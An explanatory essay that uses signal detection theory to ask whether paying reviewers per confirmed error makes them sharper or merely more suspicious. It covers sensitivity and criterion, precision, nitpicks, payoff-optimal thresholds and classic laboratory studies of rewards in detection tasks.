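# Does paying reviewers for each error they find make them better at finding errors?

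## How to tell a sharper reviewer from a more suspicious one

A per-error bounty is a payment to a reviewer for each mistake they report, usually once someone else has confirmed it. Software companies offer such bounties for security flaws, and the same arrangement can apply to anyone who checks other people's work, such as a proofreader, a referee of scientific papers, or a grader of exams. Checking is tedious, and a reviewer on a flat fee earns as much for a careless reading as for a careful one. A bounty ties the money to what the buyer wants. Whether it makes reviewers better at finding errors depends on what "better" means, a question psychologists have been able to state precisely since the 1950s.

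Suppose a grader checks worked answers in mathematics and flags each step that looks wrong. The first batch has 50 answers of 20 steps each, and 100 of the 1,000 steps contain an error. On a flat fee, the grader flags 50 of those 100 steps. The employer then offers money for every confirmed error and provides a second batch of the same size and difficulty, also with 100 wrong steps. This time the grader flags 70 of them.

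A grader can find more errors without getting better at spotting them. A grader who flagged all 1,000 steps, for example, would catch all 100 errors without reading the steps. A less extreme version of this is quite likely, in which the grader reads exactly as before but calls doubtful steps wrong more readily. The number of errors found would not distinguish this grader from one who has started to rework the algebra.

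### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes a sharper reviewer from a more suspicious one. Communication engineers developed it in the early 1940s for noisy channels. According to the teaching notes *Theory of Signal Detectability*, psychologists adopted it a decade later to separate how well a listener hears a faint tone from how willing the listener is to report one. The theory applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of items apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and industrial inspection among its uses.

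Each step the grader reads has one of four outcomes. Flagging a real error is a hit, and passing over one is a miss. Flagging a sound step is a false alarm, and leaving one alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound steps that the grader flags. Together, H and F determine the rates of all four outcomes.

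In this theory, every step leaves the grader with some impression of how wrong it looks. Most errors look worse than most sound steps, but some errors look fine, and a sound step may look odd if it takes an unfamiliar shortcut. On a scale of how wrong a step looks, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound steps and one for errors, with the curve for errors further to the right. The grader picks a point on the scale and flags every step that looks worse than that. Moving the point to the left raises both hits and false alarms. The grader can get more hits without more false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

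Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the grader's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0 the grader leans neither way; a positive c means that the grader wants more evidence before flagging, and a negative c means less. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate itself. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of mammogram reading, drops the word altogether to avoid the clash.) The formulas are:

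d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area under the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Both formulas follow from the picture if the sound-step curve peaks at 0, the error curve peaks at d′, and the cut-off is at t. If a share F of the sound-step curve lies above t, then t = −z(F). If a share H of the error curve lies above t, then d′ − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, so the cut-off's position relative to it is t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models, to separate how well a model distinguishes when to act from how readily it acts.

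Before the bounty, the grader's hit rate was 50%, and suppose the false-alarm rate was 10%. After the bounty, the hit rate is 70%. Whether the grader became sharper or only more suspicious depends on how the false-alarm rate changed, and the table shows two possibilities.

| | Before the bounty | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 22.4% | 10% |
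| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Errors flagged (of 100) | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Sound steps flagged (of 900) | 90 | 202 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 36% | 26% | 44% |

In case A the grader is more suspicious but no sharper. In case B the grader is sharper and no readier to flag a sound step than before. The criterion, c, falls in both cases because it measures the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. In case B the cut-off stays 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound step, but the error curve moves to the right, which moves the midpoint to the right too. A fall in c is therefore poor evidence of greater suspicion unless the false-alarm rate has also risen.

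Real results will often mix the two. A hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15% would give a d′ of 1.56, which reflects a smaller improvement plus some extra readiness to flag. If the false-alarm rate were 30% instead, d′ would drop to 1.05, and the grader would find more errors than before the bounty but be worse at telling them from sound work.

On a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate, the possible results for any fixed d′ lie on one curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the grader flags nothing to the corner where the grader flags everything. A grader who changes only the criterion moves along the curve. The results before the bounty and in case A lie on the same curve, while the result in case B lies above it. *Theory of Signal Detectability* includes payoffs among the things that move people along a curve, and a bounty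 is a payoff that should, in theory, lead them to flag more. The area under the curve is the chance that the grader, shown one wrong step and one sound step side by side, would pick out the wrong one. That chance is about 82% when d′ is 1.28 and 90% when it is 1.81.

A grader who rates their confidence in each judgement can produce a whole curve in one sitting. The flags the grader is certain of give one point, and adding the probable ones gives a second, further along. Stanislaw and Todorov also recommend ratings because d′ is independent of the criterion only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, which ratings can test but a single pair of rates cannot. They consider the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and that doubt applies to some of the laboratory work on rewards.

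Sensitivity is hard to measure in reviewers who rarely raise false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a paper on how people watch for rare events, points out that when false alarms start near zero, a loss of sensitivity looks like a more cautious criterion, because false alarms can hardly fall any further. A similar problem arises when reviewers start flagging more, which is the change that matters for bounties. If a grader flags half the errors and only one sound step in 1,000, a pure shift of criterion that raised hits to 70% would raise false alarms to about five in 1,000. On a batch with 200 sound steps, the grader would go from probably no false alarms to about one. Small batches also give unreliable estimates of d′. Even with the 1,000 steps of the example, the standard error on the change in d′ between two batches is about 0.2, against a true change of 0.52 in case B.

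### Two measured examples

Neither of the following studies involved a bounty, but each shows one of the two patterns in actual reviewers.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. They kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed but varied the account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, from no account to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have verified every requirement. The auditors rejected more recommendations when given the long accounts. With evidence that did not identify which restaurant it described, false alarms went from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest, c from −0.94 to −1.58, and d′ from 2.42 to 2.68. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, so almost all the extra rejections fell on correct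 recommendations.

This is close to case A, but the steady d′ is weaker evidence than the rise in false alarms, because at hit rates so close to 100%, d′ depends on a handful of misses and on the statistical correction for extreme rates. The shift also varied widely between models. One model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two Anthropic models in the panel changed little.

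*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports the sharper pattern. Analysts learned to tell AI-generated images from real ones, and the measurements suggest that they had not simply learned to answer "AI" more often. That was a concern because the training session showed them 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, and a bounty raises a similar concern about reviewers. d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by 0.12, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Together, these changes mean that z(H) rose by 0.30 and z(F) fell by 0.06. Hits went up and false alarms, if anything, went down, which is case B.

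An employer can benefit from a more suspicious reviewer. In case A the employer gets 20 more errors found and 112 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues make the same calculation for their auditors and get a break-even ratio of about fifteen. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how a low criterion helped in radiology. Radiologists had been disagreeing about the same X-rays, partly because they required different amounts of evidence, and the remedy was to read every image with a low criterion and then re-read the positive ones with a strict one. But an employer who wants reviewers to use a lower criterion can ask them to, without paying a bounty in the belief that it makes them sharper.

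### What the flags reveal on their own

Someone who runs a bounty seldom knows the hit rate. Reviewers submit flags, and an adjudicator, the person or process that rules on them, accepts or rejects each one. The natural statistic is precision, the share of flags that are real errors. In the example, precision starts at 36% (50 of 140 flags). It falls to 26% (70 of 272) in case A and rises to 44% (70 of 160) in case B. In case A, the adjudicator has 132 extra flags to read, of which 20 are real errors.

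Precision gives the right verdict here because the example holds two other things still. One is prevalence, the share of steps that really contain an error. For a prevalence p,

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Precision depends on how many errors the batch contains, even if the grader doesn't change. With the original grader's 50% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, precision is 68% if 300 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, but 9% if only 20 are. If an employer introduced a bounty in the same month that the answers got better, precision would fall sharply and the employer might blame the bounty.

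The other is the hit rate. Suppose the grader keeps the original d′ of 1.28 but flags only the most blatant mistakes, so that hits fall to 20% and false alarms to 1.7%. About 20 of the 35 flags are then real errors, a precision of 57%. That is higher than in case B, even though the grader is no sharper than before and now misses 80 errors. Nobody sees those 80, because an adjudicator rules on flags and has no reason to look at unflagged steps.

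Overall accuracy is no better a measure. The grader gets 86% of steps right before the bounty, 77% in case A and 88% in case B, but a grader who never flagged anything would get 90%.

Computing d′ requires knowing which errors the reviewer missed, and one way to know is to plant errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into computer code and describe each one, which let the researchers count misses as well as hits. However, their hit rate is for the planted bugs, which were harder to spot and more severe on average than the naturally occurring bugs in their other test set. A person had already caught all of those natural bugs.

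### Reviewing as a search

The grader in the example gives a verdict on each of 1,000 steps, 900 of which are sound, so 900 false alarms are possible. Most reviewing has no such fixed list of items. A referee can object to a definition, a missing control, a citation, or the same equation for two different reasons, or raise no objections. Without a number of sound items to divide by, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or an ordinary d′.

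Hearing researchers met this problem early. In *Operating Characteristics, Signal Detectability and the Method of Free Response*, Egan, Greenburg and Schulman (1961) had listeners press a key whenever they heard a tone in a stretch of noise, without telling them how many tones to expect. Every press was a "yes", and the difficulty was telling hits from false alarms. A radiologist's task has the same structure, but in space instead of time, because the radiologist does not know in advance how many tumours an image holds or where they are. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* traces the method from hearing research to radiology.

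The free-response version of the ROC curve still plots the share of real errors found on its vertical axis, but its horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per image, or per answer in the grader's case, which has no upper limit. The grader makes 1.8 false flags per answer before the bounty. After it, the grader makes 4.0 in case A and still 1.8 in case B. If the grader rates its confidence in each flag, we can test for sharpness directly by discarding the least confident flags from after the bounty until only 1.8 false ones per answer remain, then counting the real errors still flagged. That count should be back at about 50 if the grader has only grown more suspicious, but still 70 if it has become sharper.

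A free-response analysis also measures whether the reviewer pointed to the right place. If a radiologist misses the tumour and marks a harmless shadow on the same image, a yes-or-no score counts the image as a success because it did contain cancer. The free-response score counts one miss and one false mark. Similarly, a reviewer paid by bounty might call a flawed proof wrong for a mistaken reason and miss the real error. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that 98% of their auditors' hits named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke.

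Even so, we don't know how many false marks a reviewer could make. The textbook chapter *Chapter 25 Empirical plots* distinguishes the suspicious places a reader marks from those a reader considers but leaves unmarked. Nobody can observe the second kind, so we can't tell how far the curve would continue if the reader lowered their standards. An early mathematical model predicted that marks would increase without limit as standards dropped. Observed curves stop well short of that, which the chapter attributes to readers marking only places they think could be a tumour. In screening mammography, an expert typically considers fewer than three places per patient, and about 80% of healthy patients get no marks. But those experts would get into trouble for making too many false marks. A reviewer of prose or code who is paid per accepted flag has more material to object to and more reason to keep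 looking.

### Nitpicks

A nitpick is a flag on a real flaw that is too small to matter for the purpose of the review, such as untidy notation in a proof whose logic is in question. Because the flaw exists, a nitpick is not a false alarm, and an adjudicator who checks only whether the reviewer is right will pay for it.

Suppose the grader keeps the 140 original flags and adds 80 true remarks about notation. An adjudicator who accepts every true remark now confirms 130 of the 220 flags. The number of errors found appears to rise from 50 to 130, and precision from 36% to 59%, but the grader has caught no additional mistakes that affect an answer. If only those mistakes count, precision falls to 23%.

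So the reviewer needs two boundaries, one between sound and flawed work and another between trivial and important flaws. Ability to tell the difference and readiness to report are separate at the second boundary too. A reviewer may be unable to tell a serious gap from a cosmetic one, or may see the difference and report both because both pay. Medical imaging partly addresses this through scoring. *Chapter 25 Empirical plots* weights each tumour by its clinical importance, and the weights within one patient add up to one, so a reader of the scans cannot make up for missing the dangerous tumour by finding several minor ones.

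McAleese and colleagues faced the same difficulty with AI systems that write critiques of code. They ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. A single score would hide this trade-off, so their raters judged separately whether a critique caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch the bug and to include something spurious. But the second rating combined invented bugs with nitpicks, which need different remedies. An adjudicator can reject an invented bug by checking the code, but can reject a nitpick only if someone has already decided which problems are too minor to count.

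## What theory predicts when each error earns money

Suppose the employer offers $10 for each confirmed error and may deduct something for each false alarm. A reviewer reaches a step that looks odd but could be sound. Whether flagging it earns money on average depends on how likely the step is to be wrong and on the size of the reward and any deduction.

### When a flag pays

Let q be the grader's probability that the step is wrong. A flag brings the value of a hit with probability q and the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − q. Leaving the step alone brings the cost of a miss with probability q and the value of a correct pass with probability 1 − q. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets the two expected values against each other, which gives the rule to flag when

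q/(1 − q) > (value of correct pass + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss).

Most bounties pay nothing for a correct pass and charge nothing for a miss. If a confirmed error earns b and a false flag costs k, the right-hand side shrinks to k/b, and the rule becomes

flag when q > k/(b + k).

With a bounty of $10 and a penalty of $2, flagging a step pays on average if the step has more than a one in six chance of being wrong. For example, five flags on steps with a 20% chance of being wrong earn $10 once and cost $2 four times, on average, for a net gain of $2.

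The grader's probability q depends partly on how the step looks and partly on prevalence, p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a step is wrong equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that appearance is among errors than among sound steps. The grader should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct pass + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)].

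If the two bell curves are equally wide, the optimal criterion is c = ln β*/d′, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same formula. In the grader's batch one step in ten is wrong, so β* is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and a grader with a d′ of 1.28 should set c at 0.46. On the flat fee c was 0.64, so the grader should flag slightly more steps under these terms.

A reviewer who cared only about money would do this, but people may not. Dusoir (1975), in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, reviewed the competing accounts of how payoffs change people's criteria and found none of them adequately supported. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, describe several experiments in which people settled on a criterion between the one that would earn the most and the one that would produce the fewest mistakes.

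### Free flags make sharpness worthless

If a false flag costs nothing, k and the threshold are both 0. Any chance of an error then justifies a flag, so the best policy is to flag every step, which earns p × b, or $1.00 per step and $1,000 for the batch. A grader who recognised every error would also earn $1,000, because the batch has only 100 errors to pay for. Better discrimination earns nothing extra, so the bounty gives the grader no reason to read the answers.

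With a penalty, expected earnings per step are pbH − (1 − p)kF, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The table gives the earnings from 1,000 steps for the two levels of d′ in the earlier example, assuming a $10 bounty and the most profitable criterion in each case.

| Penalty for a false flag | Flag when the chance of error exceeds | Earnings at d′ = 1.28 | Earnings at d′ = 1.81 | Gain from being sharper |
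| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $1 | 9% | $506 | $653 | $147 |
| $2 | 17% | $328 | $521 | $193 |
| $5 | 33% | $140 | $342 | $202 |
| $10 | 50% | $58 | $224 | $166 |

At a penalty of $2, the sharper grader earns about $0.52 per step and the other earns about $0.33. The penalty creates that difference, but it also lowers both graders' earnings, so the employer may have to raise the flat fee to compensate. A very large penalty weakens the incentive again because even the sharper grader flags so little, and it leaves graders more exposed to an adjudicator's mistakes.

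An employer may care more about whether the grader reads the work at all than about how sharp the grader becomes. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) study a similar problem, applied to peer grading in classrooms. They look for the payment rule that gives a forecaster the largest expected gain from making an effort, with payments kept within a fixed range. When the forecaster estimates a single quantity, the best rule pays least, on average, to someone whose estimate is the prior average, which is all a person would know without making an effort.

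The same reasoning suggests pairing the bounty with a penalty of pb/(1 − p), or $1.11 here, at which a blind flag breaks even. At that penalty, a grader with a d′ of 1.28 earns $478 by reading the batch and nothing by flagging at random. Lowering the penalty would make blind flags profitable, while raising it would take money from the grader who reads, even though blind flags already earn nothing.

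Winterfeldt and Edwards doubted that payoffs of this kind control people very tightly. They calculated that when both kinds of correct answer pay equally, a cut-off one standard deviation from the best one reduces earnings by at most about 10%. The grader would lose much more from a mistake of that size, but very little from a small one. At a penalty of $2, a grader who kept the old flat-fee cut-off would earn $320 instead of $328. The grader in case A, who flagged 202 sound steps, would earn $296.

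Winterfeldt and Edwards also considered a person who ignores the task, whom they call a grasshopper, after Aesop. If the task is so hard that the best possible performance is 60% correct, someone who guesses earns five-sixths as much as someone who tries, and if flags are free, the grasshopper earns as much as someone who tries.

Their main remedy was to raise the stakes. A $20 bounty with a $4 penalty leaves the threshold at one in six but doubles the gain from being sharper, from $193 to $386. In this model, the ratio of penalty to bounty determines how readily the grader should flag, and the size of both determines how much effort is worthwhile. Larger stakes may also make reviewers more consistent, which alone would raise measured sensitivity. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that a person with a true d′ of 2.0 whose criterion varied by one standard deviation would appear to have a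 d′ of 1.4, while losing less than a tenth of their earnings.

### Errors have to be found first

The argument against free flags assumes that the grader already has an impression of every step and can flag any of them without effort. Real reviewers have to find a problem and then explain it, which takes time, and a bounty can pay for that time.

The effort of writing up a flag works much like a penalty. If each report takes time worth w to the reviewer, flagging is worthwhile when q > (k + w)/(b + k), where q is the chance that the step is wrong, b is the bounty and k is the fine for a false flag. With a $10 bounty, no fine and an explanation that takes $2 worth of effort, the reviewer should flag only steps with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and raising d′ from 1.28 to 1.81 is worth $161 per batch. The zero-return result therefore applies only where reports are nearly effortless,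 as with a tick-box, or where an adjudicator accepts a vague complaint.

A bounty can also pay reviewers to look a second time. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall had six high-school students listen for a faint tone in noise. On some trials the students heard six intervals, all with the tone or all without it, and gave a judgement after each one. In a group that answered yes or no, average d′ rose from 1.19 after the first interval to 2.34 after the sixth. In a group that rated how likely a tone was, it rose from 1.07 to 2.92, following the theoretical prediction that d′ grows with the square root of the number of looks.

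On other trials the students decided when to stop. They lost one point for each look, gained 30 for a correct answer and lost 30 for a wrong one. When the tone was present half the time, the two groups took about four and three looks on average and reached a d′ of about 2.8. Swets and Birdsall kept those stakes fixed, so their experiment shows that looking longer improves detection, but it didn't test whether higher pay makes people look longer. Swets, Green and colleagues report briefly in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, without giving figures, that the number of looks varied appropriately with the value of the outcomes and the cost of looking.

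By the square-root rule, two independent looks at every step would raise the grader's d′ from 1.28 to 1.81, which is the improvement in case B. With a $10 bounty and a $2 penalty, the second look is worth $193, or about 19 cents per step. A grader who values the extra time and effort at less than that should take the second look.

But repeated readings of the same step are not independent. Swets and colleagues also repeated trials with the same noise each time, and estimated that about half of the noise affecting detection arose inside the listener. If the grader's inconsistency and the step's ambiguity add equal amounts of noise, rereading can average out only the inconsistency, and d′ would never exceed 1.81 however many times the grader reread the step. Reworking the algebra by another method is not subject to this limit because it brings in new evidence.

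### A model with two stages

Researchers who study visual search, such as looking for a tumour on a scan, separate finding from judging. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long the person searches before giving up. A bounty should make a reviewer flag possible errors on less evidence and search longer before giving up.

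*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop searching as a trade-off between saving time and risking a missed target. Research on factory inspection treats this decision as an economic choice, and *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives the best stopping time for defects scattered at random along a line.

A simple version shows how a bounty buys time. Suppose each undiscovered error has a 2% chance per minute of catching the reviewer's eye, and the reviewer values a minute at 50 cents. At $10 per error, another minute is worthwhile as long as the reviewer expects more than 2.5 errors to remain, because 2.5 × 2% × $10 is 50 cents. At $20, the reviewer continues until only 1.25 remain. In a document that starts with ten errors, that means searching for about 105 minutes instead of 70. Doubling the bounty halves the number of errors left. (This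 assumes that all errors are equally visible. If the remaining ones are harder to see, the extra half-hour finds fewer.)

The second stage is the judgement already described. Let a be the share of steps the grader properly examines, and suppose the grader never flags a step they have skimmed past. The overall hit rate and false-alarm rate are then each a times the corresponding rate on examined steps. Lapses, when the grader's attention has drifted and the response does not depend on the step, lower a just as skipped pages do.

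Suppose the grader examined 70% of the steps when paid the flat fee. To produce the original results, they must have flagged 71% of the errors and 14% of the sound steps they examined. The table shows what happens if the bounty gets them to examine every step, first with no change in judgement and then with a lower criterion for flagging as well.

| | Flat fee | Examines every step | Also lowers the criterion |
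| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps examined | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors flagged (of 100) | 50 | 71 | 83 |
| Sound steps flagged (of 900) | 90 | 129 | 225 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Measured d′ | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

Of the 33 additional errors, 21 come from examining more steps and 12 from the lower criterion. Measured d′ rises even though the grader is no better at judging a step they have examined, because d′ under the flat fee reflected both their judgement and their inattention. The rise is still a real improvement for the employer. Examining more steps adds hits and false alarms in the same proportion, so precision stays at 36% until the criterion drops. If prevalence is steady, a rise in flags suggests more coverage when precision is constant and a lower criterion when precision falls.

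The strongest theoretical argument for a bounty on each error is that it gives reviewers a reason to pay attention, which they may not be doing for a flat fee. The argument fails if reviewers face no penalty for flagging steps they haven't examined, because they can then collect the bounty without paying attention.

### Rare errors

Suppose the answers improve and only 10 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. With the same $10 bounty and $2 penalty, β* rises from 1.8 to 19.8. A grader with a d′ of 1.28 who maximized earnings would flag fewer than 5% of the errors and make less than $2 from the whole batch. Taking a second look at every step would add about $11, or roughly a cent per step, which is too little to get many people to read carefully.

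Landy describes the same conflict in airport baggage screening and mammography, where the rarity of targets favors raising fewer alarms and the harm from a miss favors raising more. The two factors multiply in the formula for β*, so a higher bounty can offset rarity. Restoring the grader's old criterion would take a bounty of $110 per error if the penalty stayed at $2. Planting known errors is another remedy because it makes errors more common in the work under review.

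People also become more cautious when targets are rare, even without calculating what they would earn. Caruso and colleagues report that making targets rare has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% in visual search experiments, mostly because people adopt a stricter criterion, with little change in d′. The formula also assumes that reviewers know how common errors are, which reviewers of new work seldom do.

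### Work that the bounty does not count

Reviewers usually do more than find errors. They also judge whether the question was worth asking and how the author might repair the argument. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract can be a flat wage, provided the employee will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

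This complicates the case for paying reviewers to search more. The extra half-hour of searching in the earlier example might come out of the reviewer's leisure, or out of the time they would have spent considering whether the main argument holds. The count of confirmed errors would rise either way. Even among errors, a bounty favours those that an adjudicator can confirm quickly. A wrong sign in an equation is easy to prove, whereas a missing control or an unstated assumption may take pages of argument to earn the same $10.

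Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A journal could pay a bounty to someone who checks the calculations and a flat fee to the referee who assesses the paper.

### Pride and embarrassment

The flat-fee grader flagged half the errors without earning anything for them, so money can't be the only motive. They acted as if they flagged anything with more than about a 20% chance of being an error. That threshold would make sense if each hit gave them $4 worth of satisfaction and each false alarm caused $1 worth of embarrassment. The dollar amounts are illustrative, since the grader's behaviour implies only the 4-to-1 ratio.

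If those feelings persist, a $10 bounty without a penalty lowers the threshold to 1/(10 + 4 + 1), or one in 15. The grader flags much more than before, but not everything. If the grader instead comes to see false alarms as the adjudicator's problem, the embarrassment disappears and flagging everything is again the best policy.

Pay can also reduce the satisfaction of finding errors, which economists call crowding out. If a $2 bounty made the grader see error-finding as piecework, and so removed $4 worth of pride, the total reward for each hit would fall from $4 to $2. A $10 bounty would more than make up for the same loss. The opposite effect, crowding in, is also plausible. A junior reviewer may take a bounty as a sign that the employer really wants criticism, and feel less awkward about reporting a senior colleague's mistake. Signal detection theory takes these values as given, so it cannot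 predict which effect will be larger.

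## Laboratory experiments that change the price of hits, misses and false alarms

The closest laboratory counterpart to paying reviewers for each error they find is an experiment reported in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963). National Guard trainees sat alone in soundproof booths, each facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit in turn around the ring, four a second. About once every five minutes a lamp failed to light, and the trainee was supposed to press a button.

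For the first hour, 20 of the trainees gained 20 cents (a little over $2 in today's money) for each failure they reported and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. Another 20 did the same job without any reward. Neither group lost money for reporting a failure that hadn't happened. After a 20-minute rest, everyone watched for another 90 minutes with no money at stake.

The paid trainees caught significantly more failures in the first 20 minutes, but no more than the others in the remaining 40 minutes. The effect was small. Bergum and Lehr's analysis of variance implies that the early advantage was at most about one extra signal out of four, and that the groups differed by less than half a signal out of 12 over the full hour. In the second session, the groups performed equally at first, but the trainees who had lost their pay did significantly worse in the last hour. Over the 90 minutes,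 they caught about 1.5 fewer signals out of 18. Bergum and Lehr concluded that withdrawing a reward leaves people less motivated than if they had never had one. Ending a temporary bounty could have the same effect on reviewers.

The recorders logged every button press, but Bergum and Lehr report only the correct ones, so we can't calculate d′. This matters because a watcher who isn't penalized for false presses should become more willing to press. About 4,800 lamps were due to light in each 20-minute period. If a trainee began with one false press per 1,000 lamps and went from catching half the failures to catching 70% only by lowering the criterion, false presses would rise from about five to about 24 per period. A trainee who improved by becoming more attentive would show no such increase.

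The timing weakly suggests that the early burst came from extra attention that the trainees could not sustain. The price of a signal stayed the same for the whole hour, so a criterion that depended only on the price should have too. But the trainees were also learning how rarely a lamp failed, which could have made them stricter.

Some of the other measures that Bergum and Lehr tried worked better than money. Ten-minute breaks kept detection almost constant over 90 minutes of watching, and occasional visits from a sergeant or a lieutenant colonel raised it throughout a session of more than two hours.

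### Payoffs that move the criterion

Other experimenters did count false alarms, and they mostly found that payoffs change how readily people report a signal. *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology* (Galanter, 1978) plots results from an experiment Galanter and Holman published in 1967, which varied the payoffs but kept the signal the same. A strict schedule of the kind they used pays 10 cents for a hit and charges $1 for a false alarm, so a listener should say "yes" only when at least 90% sure. A lenient one pays $1 for a hit and charges very little for a false alarm. As the schedules became more lenient, hits and false alarms rose together along a single ROC curve, as in case A, where the grader flags more but is no better at telling errors from correct work.

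Galanter's schedules change several prices at once. In *The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification of Signals* (1966), Levine varied them more separately, raising the value of a detection in one set of changes and the cost of misses and false alarms in another. The 72 listeners kept watch for quiet tones and had to say which tone they had heard. Listeners facing higher costs detected fewer tones and demanded more evidence before responding, but their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Raising the value of a detection had no effect.

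The result for costs matches the theory. If a hit earns b, and a miss and a false alarm each cost k, the payoff part of the optimal criterion is k/(b + k). When a hit earns 10 cents, raising both costs from 1 to 10 cents raises this ratio from 1/11 to 1/2, so the listener should become stricter.

But the same formula predicts that value matters just as much as cost. In an illustrative case with costs of 1 cent, raising the value of a hit from 1 cent to 10 cents lowers the ratio from 1/2 to 1/11. For a listener with a d′ of 1.28, that should move the criterion by 1.3 standard deviations, enough to turn a cautious listener into one who readily reports signals. Levine found no sign of such a shift, and in a further auditory vigilance experiment, costs also moved the criterion while value had little effect.

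This may be a problem for bounties, which work by raising the value of a hit. It suggests that adding a $2 fine could change a reviewer's behaviour more than doubling a $10 reward would. A very large bounty may also not make up for the rarity of errors.

The finding that d′ stayed steady is less secure, because near-zero false alarm rates, which are common when signals are rare, can hide a loss of sensitivity. Levine's listeners also detected fewer signals as the session went on. He attributed this entirely to their becoming stricter about reporting a signal, but the same doubt applies to that conclusion.

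### Criteria move less than they should

When payoffs move the criterion, they usually move it too little. Winterfeldt and Edwards cite experiments by Green in 1960 and by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall in 1961 in which people's answers were closer to an even split between "yes" and "no" than was most profitable. People said "yes" too rarely when the payoffs favoured "yes", and too often when the payoffs favoured "no".

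Researchers have disagreed about why. One explanation is that people treat the task as a test of their senses and care more about being correct than about earning money. Green's explanation was that a slightly wrong criterion barely reduces what people earn. Winterfeldt and Edwards thought the existing experiments could not settle the question because most paid a few cents or less per response. Larger payments were feasible, since Swensson had staked up to $10 on a single response in 1968.

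*Homo economicus in visual search* offers a third explanation. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often the object appeared and what people gained or lost by finding or missing it. They argue that earlier researchers had wrongly judged behaviour against the amount of money on offer rather than its value to the person. Ten dollars may not feel ten times as good as one dollar. Once they allowed for this, their subjects maximized expected reward. This also makes the theory easier to satisfy, because some choices that look like mistakes in dollars will be optimal for a suitable set of private values. Either way, an employer who sets the bounty in dollars may find that a tenfold increase changes behaviour much less than calculated.

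This sluggishness can limit the damage from a badly designed bounty. Even if false flags carry no penalty, a reviewer who is reluctant to strongly favour one answer will stop well short of flagging every step. False alarms would still rise a lot.

Winterfeldt and Edwards also report that changing how often each kind of stimulus appears has moved people's cut-offs more than changing the payoffs. Their explanation is that a new payoff only moves the best cut-off, whereas a new frequency also changes how much a person loses by missing that cut-off. If the same holds for reviewers, planting extra errors may increase flagging more reliably than raising the payment per error.

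### Can money make people more sensitive?

The strongest case against the idea that payment improves detection comes from Swets and Sewall's 1963 paper, *Invariance of signal detectability over stages of practice and levels of motivation*. They held that listeners improve with practice only during their first few minutes with a task. On this view, anyone who understands the task already hears as well as they can, and payment can change only what they report.

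Salthouse and Somberg (1982), in *Skilled Performance*, call the claim about practice "grossly misleading" and cite tasks that people got better at with practice, including detecting faint sounds, judging pitch and reading letters. In one case, beginners could identify sequences of four tones played at five tones a second, while a highly practised listener did about as well at 500 a second. In their own experiment, Salthouse and Somberg trained 16 people on four simple tasks for 51 sessions.

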